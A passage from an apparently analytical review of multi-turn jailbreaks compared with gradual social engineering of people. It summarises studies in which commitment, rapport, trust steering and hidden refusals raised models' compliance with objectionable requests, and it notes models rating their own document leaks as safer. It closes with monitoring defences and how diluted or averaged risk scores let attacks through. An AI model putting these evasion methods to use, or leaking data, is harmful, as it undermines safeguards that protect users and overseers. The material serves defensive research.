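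In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that successful multi-turn attacks often still worked when rewritten as a single message without the model's replies. The single messages succeeded 59.2 to 88.8 percent of the time on four models, compared with 67.0 to 88.5 percent for the original conversations. This is evidence against any explanation that requires time to pass or a real exchange. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that models continue a pattern, because a model writing one long reply also reads the earlier part of that reply as it goes.

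Learning from context is a weaker explanation for the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran, because their models usually refused at first and often complied later. Something else must have outweighed the early refusals, perhaps the user's persistence or a better way of asking. Learning from context may explain how concessions build on each other, but not why a model makes the first one.

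### Commitment

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, offers the most direct comparison with people. It tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 28,000 conversations. The principles come from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper, who had earlier studied whether the foot-in-the-door effect depends on a wish to be consistent.

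The user wanted the model either to insult him or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. In the test of commitment, he first asked for something milder, either a gentler insult or instructions for making a common flavouring, and then made the real request. In the test of liking, he praised the model and made the request in the same message. Meincke and colleagues now describe this experiment as preliminary.

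Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment more rigorously in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They ran 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The requests concerned six regulated substances, chosen because the models neither always refused nor always complied, which left room for persuasion to have an effect.

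| Experiment | Principle | Compliance in control (%) | Compliance with persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, insult | Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 |
| 2025, insult | Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 |
| 2025, lidocaine | Commitment | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| 2025, lidocaine | Liking | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 2026, regulated substances | Commitment | 47 | 83 |
| 2026, regulated substances | Liking | 19 | 26 |

Commitment affects these models much more than it affects people. Dillard and colleagues' estimate for people corresponds to a rise in compliance of about 17 percentage points under the best conditions. The effect was smaller in the newer models than in GPT-4o mini, but a small first request still raised their compliance by 36 percentage points.

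It is less clear that commitment caused the rise. The control was the request alone in a fresh conversation, whereas the models in the commitment condition had already replied to the user on a similar subject, and that reply was an example of the kind of answer the user wanted next. We would expect the same result if the models were learning from context. Freedman and Fraser had added groups to separate the effect of the small favour from that of mere contact with the caller, but neither Wharton experiment has such a group for commitment.

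The other controls show that a few words can greatly change compliance. In the lidocaine control for liking, the user praised humans in general and then asked his question politely. GPT-4o mini complied 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the bare request. The message worked as well as the small first request did, although it contained no earlier commitment and no praise for the model. Flattery could hardly raise compliance further, so the lack of an effect in that row of the table doesn't show whether liking matters.

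In the control for another principle, scarcity, the model first agreed in general terms to help with an unnamed task. It then gave the insult in 13.2 percent of conversations, compared with 18.8 percent when the user simply asked. One mild insult, by contrast, raised the figure to 100 percent. That looks more like following an example than honouring a commitment, since a promise to help should also have raised the figure if commitment were the cause. But the corresponding control for lidocaine reached 47.9 percent, far above the bare request, and other differences in wording may have affected both control figures.

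The 2026 experiment's test of reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, provides another accidental comparison. Judging by the published example, the user gave the models instructions for an easier, related compound instead of asking for them. The models then complied with the real request 24 percent of the time in the control and 31 percent when the user claimed to have put effort into the instructions. When the models had written the easier instructions themselves, they complied 83 percent of the time.

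Having related material in the context was therefore not enough. This seems to conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that the attack generally still works when the whole conversation arrives as one user message. The results may differ because their long message still showed questions followed by full answers, whereas a user who supplies his own instructions gives no example of an assistant answering. Such a user may also look suspicious, since the models complied with him less often than with someone who made the bare request.

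A cleaner experiment would give the model the same easier question and answer in two forms, once as its own earlier reply and once as a conversation the user had copied from another assistant. If compliance rose equally in both, learning from context would be enough to explain the increase, and "commitment" would only be a name for it. If compliance rose mainly when the reply was the model's own, the case for something like commitment would be much stronger.

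The two explanations may describe one mechanism at different times. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They suggest that models learned from huge amounts of human writing that people tend to follow through on what they have begun, and that human raters then rewarded polite, cooperative answers. On this account, the model learns the pattern in training, and the small first request provides the context in which it applies. Self-perception theory requires people to have a view of themselves to protect, but the model would behave consistently without one.

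### Trust and friendly talk

In the experiments on commitment, the earlier turn always brought the conversation closer to the request. Rapport would have to work even when the earlier turns are unrelated to the request. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*.

Buyl and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One tried to build rapport over three turns of informal conversation, then argued against the other's usual answer to a question. Some questions were contentious, with sensible arguments on both sides, and others asked which of two politicians had done more good. The researchers recorded each model's usual answer beforehand and counted how often it changed. They also generated one argument per question in advance and used it in every condition,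 so that a friendlier speaker couldn't be more persuasive because it had a better argument.

Depending on the model, the argument alone changed 36 to 78 percent of answers to the contentious questions and 23 to 61 percent of answers about politicians. Adding rapport raised these rates significantly. The style of the friendly talk, such as humorous or empathetic, made little difference. A speaker with no instructions on how to build rapport did about as well as the others.

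The models' statements about trust were a poor guide to how easily they could be persuaded, so a developer would learn little by asking a model whether it trusted a user. Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire adapted from one that psychologists use with couples, and had them play games in which they could entrust money to the other side. Depending on how trust was built, higher questionnaire scores were either barely related to persuasion or strongly associated with less of it. For example, DeepSeek's answers hardly changed after the friendly talk, yet the talk made it especially easy to persuade, and it entrusted less money to its partner when the stakes were high.

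The baseline was a fresh conversation rather than three turns of neutral talk, so some of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation at all. The score also counted every change from the usual answer as persuasion, so if a longer context makes answers to close questions less stable, that instability would be mistaken for trust. Buyl and colleagues suggest that misplaced trust could make models easier to jailbreak, but a changed opinion about a politician does no obvious harm, and they tested no harmful requests.

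Meincke and colleagues tested objectionable requests and found that praise had some effect, though the rise in compliance among newer models was fairly small, from 19 to 26 percent. The models sometimes detected the flattery, and one model's reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". But a compliment in the same message as the request is a weak form of rapport. A week of pleasant conversation might increase compliance more, or might make the model more likely to treat the request as manipulation.

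Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *TRUSTMI* that trust affects harmful compliance. They changed a model's trust internally, without any friendly conversation. They began with 2,000 conversations in which the user makes a claim that the model can't check, such as having a qualification or having completed a step. Each conversation has two possible replies that both help the user, but only one relies on the claim.

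Lasnier and colleagues used these pairs to learn a direction for each layer of the model, a layer being one stage in its processing. They then shifted the model's representations along these directions, without changing its parameters, by replacing *h*ₗ with *h*ₗ + *α***v**ₗ, where *h*ₗ is the representation at layer *l*, **v**ₗ is the learned direction and *α* is the strength of the shift. A positive *α* makes the model rely on claims more, and a negative one makes it rely on them less. Both positive and negative shifts worked in all six models they tested.

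They next tried the shift on AgentHarm, a test in which the user asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. With *α* = −2, their strongest negative setting, the harmful score of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 25.5 to 11.2 percent. All six models did less harm when shifted toward less trust, and most did more harm when shifted toward more trust.

At *α* = −2 the models also became less useful on harmless versions of the tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from general caution. At *α* = −1 most models stayed almost as useful and still did less harm. In another test, more trust made models more likely to leak documents when an outsider asked for them, but no more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had asked for. This supports the view that the shift mainly affects whether a model does what others ask.

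Lasnier and colleagues checked whether their directions were the same ones that earlier research had linked to refusal and to flattering the user. The new directions were almost at right angles to the older ones, and shifting a model along the older ones didn't have the same effect. They acknowledge that their directions might still capture something related to trust, such as a general readiness to doubt.

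The two studies together suggest, but do not show, that friendly talk raises a model's trust and that this trust makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Buyl and colleagues showed that friendly talk changes models' answers, though not to harmful requests. Lasnier and colleagues showed that their learned direction affects harmful compliance. They did not show that friendly talk moves a model along that direction.

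The word "trust" also means different things in the two studies. For Lasnier and colleagues, a model trusts a user when it acts on a claim it can't verify, which is closer to believing a pretext than to feeling at ease with someone. A model could accept that a user is a pharmacist without any friendly conversation, or have a long, friendly chat with a user whose story it doubts. Their result may therefore be a better explanation of why false identities work on models than of why small talk would.

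To measure the missing link, researchers could hold friendly and neutral conversations with the same model and check whether its representations move along the trust direction. Choosing that direction would be awkward, because Lasnier and colleagues learned one set of directions from the user's messages and another from the model's replies, and the two sets had similar effects although they pointed in quite different directions. A conversation might therefore raise trust without moving the representations along the direction being measured. It would also help to turn trust down after the friendly conversation. If the conversation had worked through trust, most of its effect should disappear.

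### Drifting out of character

A long conversation may also change the character that the model presents. Developers train a chatbot to behave as a helpful assistant, but the same model can write as a pirate or a grieving widow. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a gradual move away from the intended character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews several studies of it, including one from 2024 in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

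*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to its usual character as an assistant. For each model, the researchers compared 15,000 user messages with where the model's next reply fell along that direction. Practical requests, including well-defined tasks, technical explanations, how-to questions and requests to improve a draft, kept the model in character. The model drifted out of character when users told it about their emotional troubles, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or describe its experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

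These findings make persona drift an unlikely explanation for why a typical Crescendo conversation works. The user asks factual questions and then requests more detail, and such messages tend to keep the model in its assistant persona. A model that stays in that persona may even be easier to attack, because developers trained it to answer practical questions.

Drift is a more plausible explanation in emotional conversations, including those with people in distress, where OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over time. It might also matter when an attacker relies on intimacy or role-play. However, the messages that go with drift differ from other messages in subject as well as warmth. For example, one user might describe his despair while another asks for help with a spreadsheet. The pattern therefore doesn't show that rapport causes drift. A model that has drifted also doesn't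 necessarily become more willing to do harm, since a model playing a pirate can still refuse a harmful request.

### Separating rapport from content

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A dull, factual reply keeps the conversation looking harmless and gives the model an example of a full answer. Commitment may be a pattern that the model learned from human writing. Trust in the user may work partly by making a doubtful request appear less harmful. Their relative importance could also differ between attacks, with content mattering most in Crescendo and trust mattering most in attacks that rely on a false identity.

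The effects of rapport and progress in content are hard to separate because real attackers are usually friendly while also moving the conversation closer to their goal with each turn. An experiment could vary the two separately by comparing four kinds of conversation that end in the same request: those with both, only rapport, only progress, or neither.

| Tone | Subject of the earlier turns | What a rise in compliance would indicate |
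|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unrelated to the request | An effect of length alone |
| Friendly | Unrelated to the request | Rapport, if the rise is larger than in the neutral version |
| Neutral | Closer to the request each time | Progress in content, if the rise is larger than with an unrelated subject |
| Friendly | Closer to the request each time | Both, and whether they strengthen each other |

A fifth group would receive the request in a fresh conversation, as the baseline. The last message would have to state the request in full, or the request would be unclear in the unrelated conversations. The researchers should also write all the earlier turns in advance, including the model's replies, and keep the conversations equally long. Otherwise a friendly user might get longer and more useful answers, and the conversations meant to test rapport would also make progress in content.

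About 300 conversations per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in compliance from 20 to 30 percent. The researchers would still need many different requests and several versions of each conversation, because compliance varied so much between the Wharton controls. They could use requests that models refuse but whose answers are harmless, such as requests for insults, and then check the main result on more serious requests.

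If friendly talk about unrelated subjects raised compliance well above neutral talk, models would have a weakness much like the one the insurance caller tried to exploit on Thursday, when he thanked the clerk and grumbled about the computers. If only the conversations that approached the request had an effect, small talk like his would not work on a chatbot, and the attacker would do better to ask another question.

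## Whether isolated checks fail for the same reason in people and models

The claim that people and language models share one weakness rests on four premises:

1. Each request passes the check.
2. The sequence of requests does harm.
3. The check fails because it ignores the sequence.
4. All of this is true of people and models alike.

Some attacks come close to satisfying all four, such as Didi's calls to the phone company and the office tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues split up for AI agents. Each request looked ordinary to whoever received it, and only someone who had seen several could have recognised the goal. The argument is therefore more or less right about harm that comes from combining requests. But people usually apply it to gradual persuasion, in which the earlier requests change the person or model judging the later ones.

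### A shared wish for consistency

Wang and colleagues argue that people and models fail in the same way. They start from cognitive consistency theory, which holds that people feel tension when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to remove it. In their view, a harmful question puts a model in a similar conflict between helping the user and following its safety rules. The model normally resolves this by refusing. A jailbreak instead makes answering seem consistent, for example by giving the model a role with different morals or by presenting the question as science or fiction. In the gradual method, the model first answers several related questions. Refusing the next one would then be inconsistent with its own behaviour, so it answers that one too.

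If this explanation is right, the clerk and the chatbot failed through the same mental process. Wang and colleagues write that it supports the idea that models "have a human-like mind".

The results only partly fit the theory. The gradual method had its largest lead over other methods on two Claude models, where it succeeded 68.3 and 83.3 percent of the time and two other automated methods never succeeded. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded 95.0 percent of the time, but a method that reworked known jailbreak prompts reached 93.3 percent without any small first requests.

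The gradual method also worked less well on hate speech and harassment than on other topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that technical questions are easier to split into neutral parts. That is plausible, but it attributes the method's success to the content of the parts rather than to a wish for consistency, which should apply to insults as much as to hacking. In the first Wharton experiment, a mild insult did lead GPT-4o mini to give a harsher one every time. Wang and colleagues also concede that psychology can't explain jailbreaks made of meaningless strings of characters.

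The attack program added a request to the conversation history only if the model hadn't refused it, so the model's context contained its cooperation and none of its refusals. If the refusals had stayed in the context, a tendency toward consistency might have made the model more likely to refuse again.

### Two meanings of "passes"

The premise that each request passes the check could mean that each would pass if made alone, or only that each passed when it was made. Both are true in cases of harm in combination. Only the second is true in the insurance case, because the clerk would have refused to read out the record if asked on Monday.

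Studies of models often leave it unclear whether a model would answer each message in an attack on its own. Song and colleagues say that multi-turn conversations turn prompts that are benign on their own into effective attacks. But they compared their scripts with different single messages for the same goals, and didn't test each script's own messages in isolation. When Brown and colleagues sent the pieces of a split question separately, GPT-5 answered only about half of them.

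When an attacker keeps trying until one request works, nearly every request fails, so the attack isn't a series of acceptable requests. *MT-JailBench* raises the possibility that attacks over many turns may succeed more often simply because they allow more attempts. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that a series of acceptable requests led to harm.

Similarly, the premise that the sequence does harm holds for the householder's three answers but not for the insurance case, where the last request is harmful by itself. The earlier calls may have led the clerk to grant that request, but they did no damage themselves, and a good check could have recognised the harm from the last request alone.

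### A judge that ignored history could not be softened

The main difficulty is with the third premise, that the check fails because it ignores the sequence. An isolated check gives the same verdict on a request whatever the history. A softened judge refuses a request with no history but grants the same request after a particular history. A check therefore can't be both isolated and softened. An isolated check can still pass every request in a series that is harmful as a whole, because it judges each request without regard to the others.

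So neither the insurance clerk nor the answering model judged each request in isolation, whatever their instructions. If the clerk had ignored the first four calls, thanking him and grumbling would not have helped the caller.

A message filter and the answering model can both fail on the last message of the fraud conversation, for opposite reasons. The filter passes the message because it doesn't process the earlier ones, and those earlier messages lead the model to answer.

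Both the clerk and the model can fairly be said to have ignored the sequence if that means only that neither treated the earlier requests as evidence of an attack. But this comes close to restating that they didn't detect the attack, and it doesn't tell a defender what to change. The filter needs more of the history, while the clerk already had it and would have done better with less of it, or with the same facts and none of the goodwill.

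### Whether models stick to what they have done

People and models could still share a weakness if earlier exchanges make both less resistant in the same way. Wang and colleagues claimed this, and later experiments have tested it more directly.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. The ratings moved towards the side the model had argued, as people's attitudes do in similar experiments, even though the researchers had told the model that the ratings were an unrelated task and that it shouldn't base them on the essay. So telling a model to disregard its history doesn't make it an isolated check, just as a staff rule to do the same doesn't make a clerk one.

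The essay's text alone could explain this result, since a model's next words tend to match the tone of what is already in its context. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment and told the model in half of the conversations that it could freely choose which essay to write. In people, free choice strengthens the effect because they can't attribute the essay to someone else's orders. It also strengthened the effect in GPT-4o, where the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays grew from about 3.2 to 4.2 standard deviations. Differences in essay quality didn't account for the increase.

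*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary by Cummins and colleagues, disputes the interpretation. They found that the slant of an essay affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which suggests that the model is generally sensitive to the text it has read. They add that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt, which might include an offer of free choice, can change a model's answers drastically. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that new data refute the objection and that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern. Both sides may be partly right, since an essay by anyone could move the ratings and an essay the model had apparently chosen to write could move them further.

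Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, come closer to isolating a wish for consistency. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, usually gave them advice attributed to a second model, and then let them change their answers. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed 13.1 percent of its answers when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when that answer was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model.

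This is hard to explain as the model just continuing a pattern, because the same answer was in the context both times. But the tendency to stick with an answer has limits. When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time. A model that recognises a request as harmful might change course just as readily, though we can't tell from questions about latitude.

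### Four thought experiments

Four hypothetical changes to the insurance and fraud cases separate the effects of information, friendliness and small favours. In each version, the last request is written out in full, so it makes sense without the earlier ones. The table gives the expected results if an attack relied on only one of these three effects.

| Change | Harm in combination | Rapport | Consistency with own behaviour | Continuing a pattern |
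|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has no memory | Attack still works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A stranger reads the full log | Fails if the stranger recognises the goal | Mostly fails | Fails | Still works on a model |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | Still works unless the summary reveals the goal | Mostly fails | Weakened | Mostly fails |
| Friendly talk makes no progress | No gain | Attack gains | No gain | No gain |

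Suppose the clerk forgets each call as soon as she hangs up, including any warm feeling it left. The caller still has what he learned, so on Friday he is a stranger who knows the right term for the file number. He succeeds if that was all he needed, but fails if he needed her to like him or to remember that she had helped him before. But it is easier for him to keep trying, because she has forgotten that she turned him down on Wednesday.

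Like this clerk, a model starts a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Kothamasu and colleagues found that agents still completed many harmful tasks when the conversation was cleared between steps, as we would expect if the steps are harmful only in combination. Kumaran and colleagues used this lack of memory to obtain a model's first judgement without the model remembering it afterwards, which they call "impossible in human participants".

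Suppose a stranger reads a full log of the week's calls before deciding whether to release the record. He can see that the caller was charming, but he hasn't been charmed himself, so if he grants the request, the log must contain what looks like good evidence that the caller is genuine. He may also notice that opening hours, the name of a claims handler and the term for a file number are useful steps towards a customer's record. The forgetful clerk could not notice this, so a careful stranger with the log is the better protection against harm in combination.

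Taking part in a conversation and reading it as a stranger differ much less for a model than for a person. Either way, the model reads the same words afresh, and only the labels showing who wrote them change. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels matter. Ten models rated actions such as leaking a document or changing code, and they often rated the same action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 after its own turn. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself, and the bias was strongest when the model actually had just written it.

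This resembles the human difference between taking part in something and reading about it afterwards, and it fits the consistency account. However, Khullar and colleagues tested how models rate past actions, not whether they grant a user's next request. The jailbreak results support the account less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attack generally still worked when they presented the whole conversation as one user message, and Ha and colleagues found that many attacks still worked without the model's replies. A new clerk who was handed a typed description of the week's friendly calls and asked for the record would probably call her manager. Some of what persuades a model is therefore in the text itself and could also persuade a fresh copy, which is not how rapport works in people.

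In the third case, a neutral summary of what the user asked and what the model explained replaces the fraud conversation. This removes the friendly tone and the full answers that could serve as examples. If the model still complies, the bare facts were enough, perhaps because an interest in the history of fraud makes the last question look academic. The model might also comply to be consistent with the help the summary says it gave. Attributing the earlier replies to another assistant would test this second explanation, since a similar change removed the effect in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

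Among people, the equivalent of the summary is a note that one clerk leaves for the next. "Caller says he works at another branch" is neutral, but a tired clerk may write "caller works at another branch", and her colleague then treats the pretext as something the office has already checked. A summary can therefore pass on a false claim even if it omits the attacker's charm. A model that writes the summary has also read the whole conversation, so the attacker may have influenced it too.

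In the last case, the caller rings every day to talk about football and asks for the record on Friday. He gained no information or concessions from the earlier calls, so rapport is the only reason to expect him to do better than a stranger. Dolinski and colleagues' tests of short dialogues suggest that people would become somewhat more willing to comply. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that models might too, at least when the user wants them to change an opinion.

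*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that every pleasant exchange makes a model more likely to comply with a later request. Jordan asked nine models to name one institution that deserved a particular criticism. In some conversations, the model had first answered a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution. In others, it had first refused a much larger request, to rank all the institutions and declare the ranking objectively correct. People are more likely to agree to a smaller request after refusing a large one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. The table shows how often each model complied with the smaller request, in percent.

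| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
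| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The harmless question lowered compliance in every model, by 17.8 percentage points on average. This only approximates the thought experiment, since it used one factual exchange instead of a week of friendly chat. Still, if a model is continuing a pattern, having just given a full answer should, if anything, make it more likely to give another. The factual answer may have set a tone in which a blunt opinion seemed out of place.

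The results in the last column make it hard to compare people with models in general, because a pattern found in people can hold in one model and reverse in another. The refusal more than doubled Opus 5's compliance and almost eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although the two had complied at similar rates when asked directly. Even Opus 5's gain was limited to requests of this kind. When Jordan repeated the test on requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, none of the six models he tested complied significantly more often.

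### Differences between a clerk and a chatbot

Even where people and models respond similarly, an attacker has different options against each. A clerk remembers refusing a caller, and Snyder and Cunningham's experiment suggests that refusing one request makes people less willing to grant the next. With a model, an attacker can often delete the refusal by returning to an earlier point in the conversation or starting again. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that, on average, about half of an attacker's earlier messages were enough to make the same progress again, and that resuming from a shortened history without the failed turns worked better than carrying on.

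The clerk may also warn her colleagues that someone is trying to get customer records, so one failed call can make the whole office harder to fool. She may not, though, and nobody at Didi's phone company seems to have discussed the calls with colleagues. A model's refusal has no effect on the next conversation unless the service around it keeps a record. Repeated attempts are therefore probably a much more serious problem for models than for people.

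Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, whereas clerks differ in temperament, experience and mood. Suppose a story fools 2 percent of clerks. A caller who tries it on a thousand clerks will fool about twenty, but can't tell in advance which ones. Suppose instead that 2 percent of stories reliably fool a certain model. An attacker who finds one of them can use it in a thousand conversations and succeed in nearly all of them. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but finding a story that works gives the attacker far more successes against the model. Shared weaknesses also help the defender, because one fix protects every copy, while an insurer has to train a thousand clerks and then their replacements. Real models fall between these two cases, since their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

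In Freedman and Fraser's study, householders who had done a small favour remained more willing to help two weeks later, even when someone else made the second request. A favour that a model has done can influence it only while the exchange, or a note about it, remains in the context. An attacker can therefore spread a campaign against a person over a month, using several callers, but usually has to persuade a model within one conversation.

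People and models may also differ in whom they trust to begin with. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* describes research by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover (2026), who compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models with those of around a thousand people. They conclude that the models form something that looks like trust in a person, but that it "doesn't work quite like ours". This matters most for pretexts, because a false identity that convinces a clerk may not convince a model that weighs the same facts differently. It matters less for rapport, because a lender can judge whether an applicant is trustworthy without building rapport with him.

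These differences weaken the original argument mainly for shifted judgement and repeated tries. They do little to weaken it for harm in combination, where it was strongest. In those cases the attacker relies on his own memory, so it matters little whether the judge is one clerk, ten clerks or a model that forgets everything.

### Shared defences without a shared cause

A defender of the argument could accept all of this and reply that the causes of compliance don't matter much. If gradual attacks on people and models follow the same steps, a defence that interrupts those steps could protect both, even if a clerk complies out of goodwill and a model because of patterns in its context.

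This reply is good when the defence takes the decision away from the judge. If the insurer's software released a record only after the customer had entered a code, it wouldn't matter why the clerk believed the caller. The same rule would work for an AI agent with access to the records. It wouldn't help when a chatbot's answer is itself the harm, such as an explanation of how to commit fraud, because there is no customer to enter a code first.

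The reply also holds when requests are harmful only in combination. To detect the harm, someone has to look at the requests together, whether they were sent to four employees or in four conversations with a model. Doing so doesn't require knowing anything about the psychology of people or models.

To guard against judgement that has shifted during a conversation, an office can pass the final request to a colleague who has never spoken to the caller, and a service can pass it to a copy of the model that hasn't read the conversation. Either check should help, whether the shift came from liking, consistency or a pattern in the text. But these checks won't help when the requests are harmful only in combination, because the colleague or the fresh copy will grant the final request too.

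A second judge may add more protection against repeated tries when the judges are people than when they are copies of one model. If two clerks each let a caller through 2 percent of the time, independently, and both have to agree, he gets past them on 0.04 percent of attempts. Over fifty attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once falls from 64 percent to about 2 percent. Two copies of one model may be fooled by the same attempts, and then the second copy adds much less protection.

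The reason a check fails matters when the defence has to improve the judgement of the clerk or model assessing each request. An employer can teach a clerk to notice when she is doing someone a favour only because she likes him. For a model, the right change depends on what went wrong. Hiding its earlier replies might help if it was continuing their pattern, but wouldn't help if it had believed a false claim in the user's messages.

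The most obvious remedy for both people and models is to let every check read the whole history, but this remedy also needs the most care. It would help a filter that had missed harm visible only when messages are read together. However, earlier messages can't make a filter more lenient if it reads only the latest one, and letting it read the whole conversation removes that protection. Salmani and Lewis suspected that the hostile conversations in their experiment might have influenced the filter model judging them.

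## Defences that judge the whole sequence

A defender has options between judging only the latest request and judging the whole conversation, and which one fits depends on how the attack works. If the requests are harmful in combination, the defender needs a record of what the attacker asked for and received. If the conversation has shifted the target's judgement, the defender needs a judge who took no part in it and who sees the facts without the friendly talk. If the attacker keeps trying, the defender needs to count the attempts and limit them.

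The record is the hardest of these to use, because honest people make many of the same requests and the defender has to decide how much suspicion the record justifies.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one caller in 1,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.8 times as likely as an ordinary caller to ask a certain kind of question. The odds that a caller is an attacker start at 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each such question multiplies the odds by 1.8. Any one question alone raises the probability only to 0.18 percent, too low to justify a second look. Six questions raise it to 3.3 percent, and twelve, which multiply the odds by 1.8¹² ≈ 1,157, raise it to about 54 percent.

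This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. The student with a dissertation on bank fraud asks all her questions for one reason, so after the first few, the rest reveal little more about her. If her twelve questions carry only as much information as four independent ones, the probability is 1 percent instead of 54 percent. A monitor that treats such questions as independent will be most overconfident about people with an unusual but innocent interest.

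Innocent messages are evidence too. Suppose attackers ask the suspicious kind of question in 45 percent of their messages and ordinary callers in 25 percent. Each suspicious question then multiplies the odds that the caller is an attacker by 0.45/0.25, or 1.8, and any other message multiplies them by 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. Two ordinary messages therefore slightly more than cancel one suspicious question.

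A sequential test updates the evidence after every message and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Let λᵢ be the ratio for message *i*, and let *L*ₙ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. The monitor raises an alarm when *L*ₙ reaches a threshold *A*. If the ratios are correct, at most a fraction 1/*A* of ordinary callers will ever set off the alarm, however often they call. This is because an attacker is at least *A* times as likely as an ordinary caller to produce any given sequence of messages that ends in an alarm. The attacker's probabilities for these sequences add up to at most 1, so the ordinary caller's add up to at most 1/*A*.

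With *A* = 1,000, twelve suspicious questions in a row set off the alarm. But if only 45 percent of an attacker's messages are suspicious questions, the alarm takes more than 70 messages on average to go off, and most escalating conversations are much shorter. If only a third are, the attacker on average looks slightly more innocent as the conversation goes on.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) solves part of this problem. It adds up the logarithms of the ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so an attacker can't use a month of innocent calls to offset later suspicious ones. However, the reset also removes the guarantee for ordinary callers. Almost anyone who calls for long enough will eventually set off an alarm, and the defender can only choose how rarely that happens.

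Averaging the risk scores of individual turns loses the evidence that a sequential test collects. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every turn has the same risk score *s*, then any weighted average of the scores is Σ*w*ᵢ*s* / Σ*w*ᵢ = *s*, however many turns there are. If the threshold is 0.7, an attacker whose turns each score 0.5 can therefore continue indefinitely without being flagged.

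Corll's formula starts with the highest score of any turn. It then adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that looked suspicious, and adds more if they were suspicious in different ways. A conversation of four turns that each score 0.5 gets 0.95, which is enough to block it. But the formula keeps some of the weakness of an average because it uses the share of suspicious turns, not their number. Forty such turns score no higher than four, and harmless messages still dilute the result.

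The formula caught 90.8 percent of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20 percent of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in known jailbreak prompts, and the detector looks for telltale phrases. Raising one setting from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, because a large group of these attacks had scores just below the threshold. Real attacks would probably be less uniform. The formula caught none of the attacks in a collection of gradual escalations in innocuous language, because every score it added up was zero.

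### Records, colleagues and limits in an office

The insurer in the invented case could keep a shared log of what callers ask for and what they are told. On Friday the clerk would then see that someone had asked about claims handlers on Tuesday and file numbers on Wednesday. But if she searched only by the caller's name, he could avoid detection by giving a different one. Searching by subject would be more useful, because a request for a customer's record would also bring up recent questions about how the office identifies records.

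Even then, most of the callers the log flagged would be honest, since new employees ask what things are called and customers ask who is handling their claim. A flag is therefore a better reason to check a caller's identity than to refuse the caller.

A second person can help if the clerk's judgement has shifted, provided that person makes a fresh decision. If the clerk tells a colleague that the caller is a lovely man from another branch, she passes on his pretext and her own good impression of him. It would be safer to give the colleague a written request stating which record the caller wants and how the office has verified his identity.

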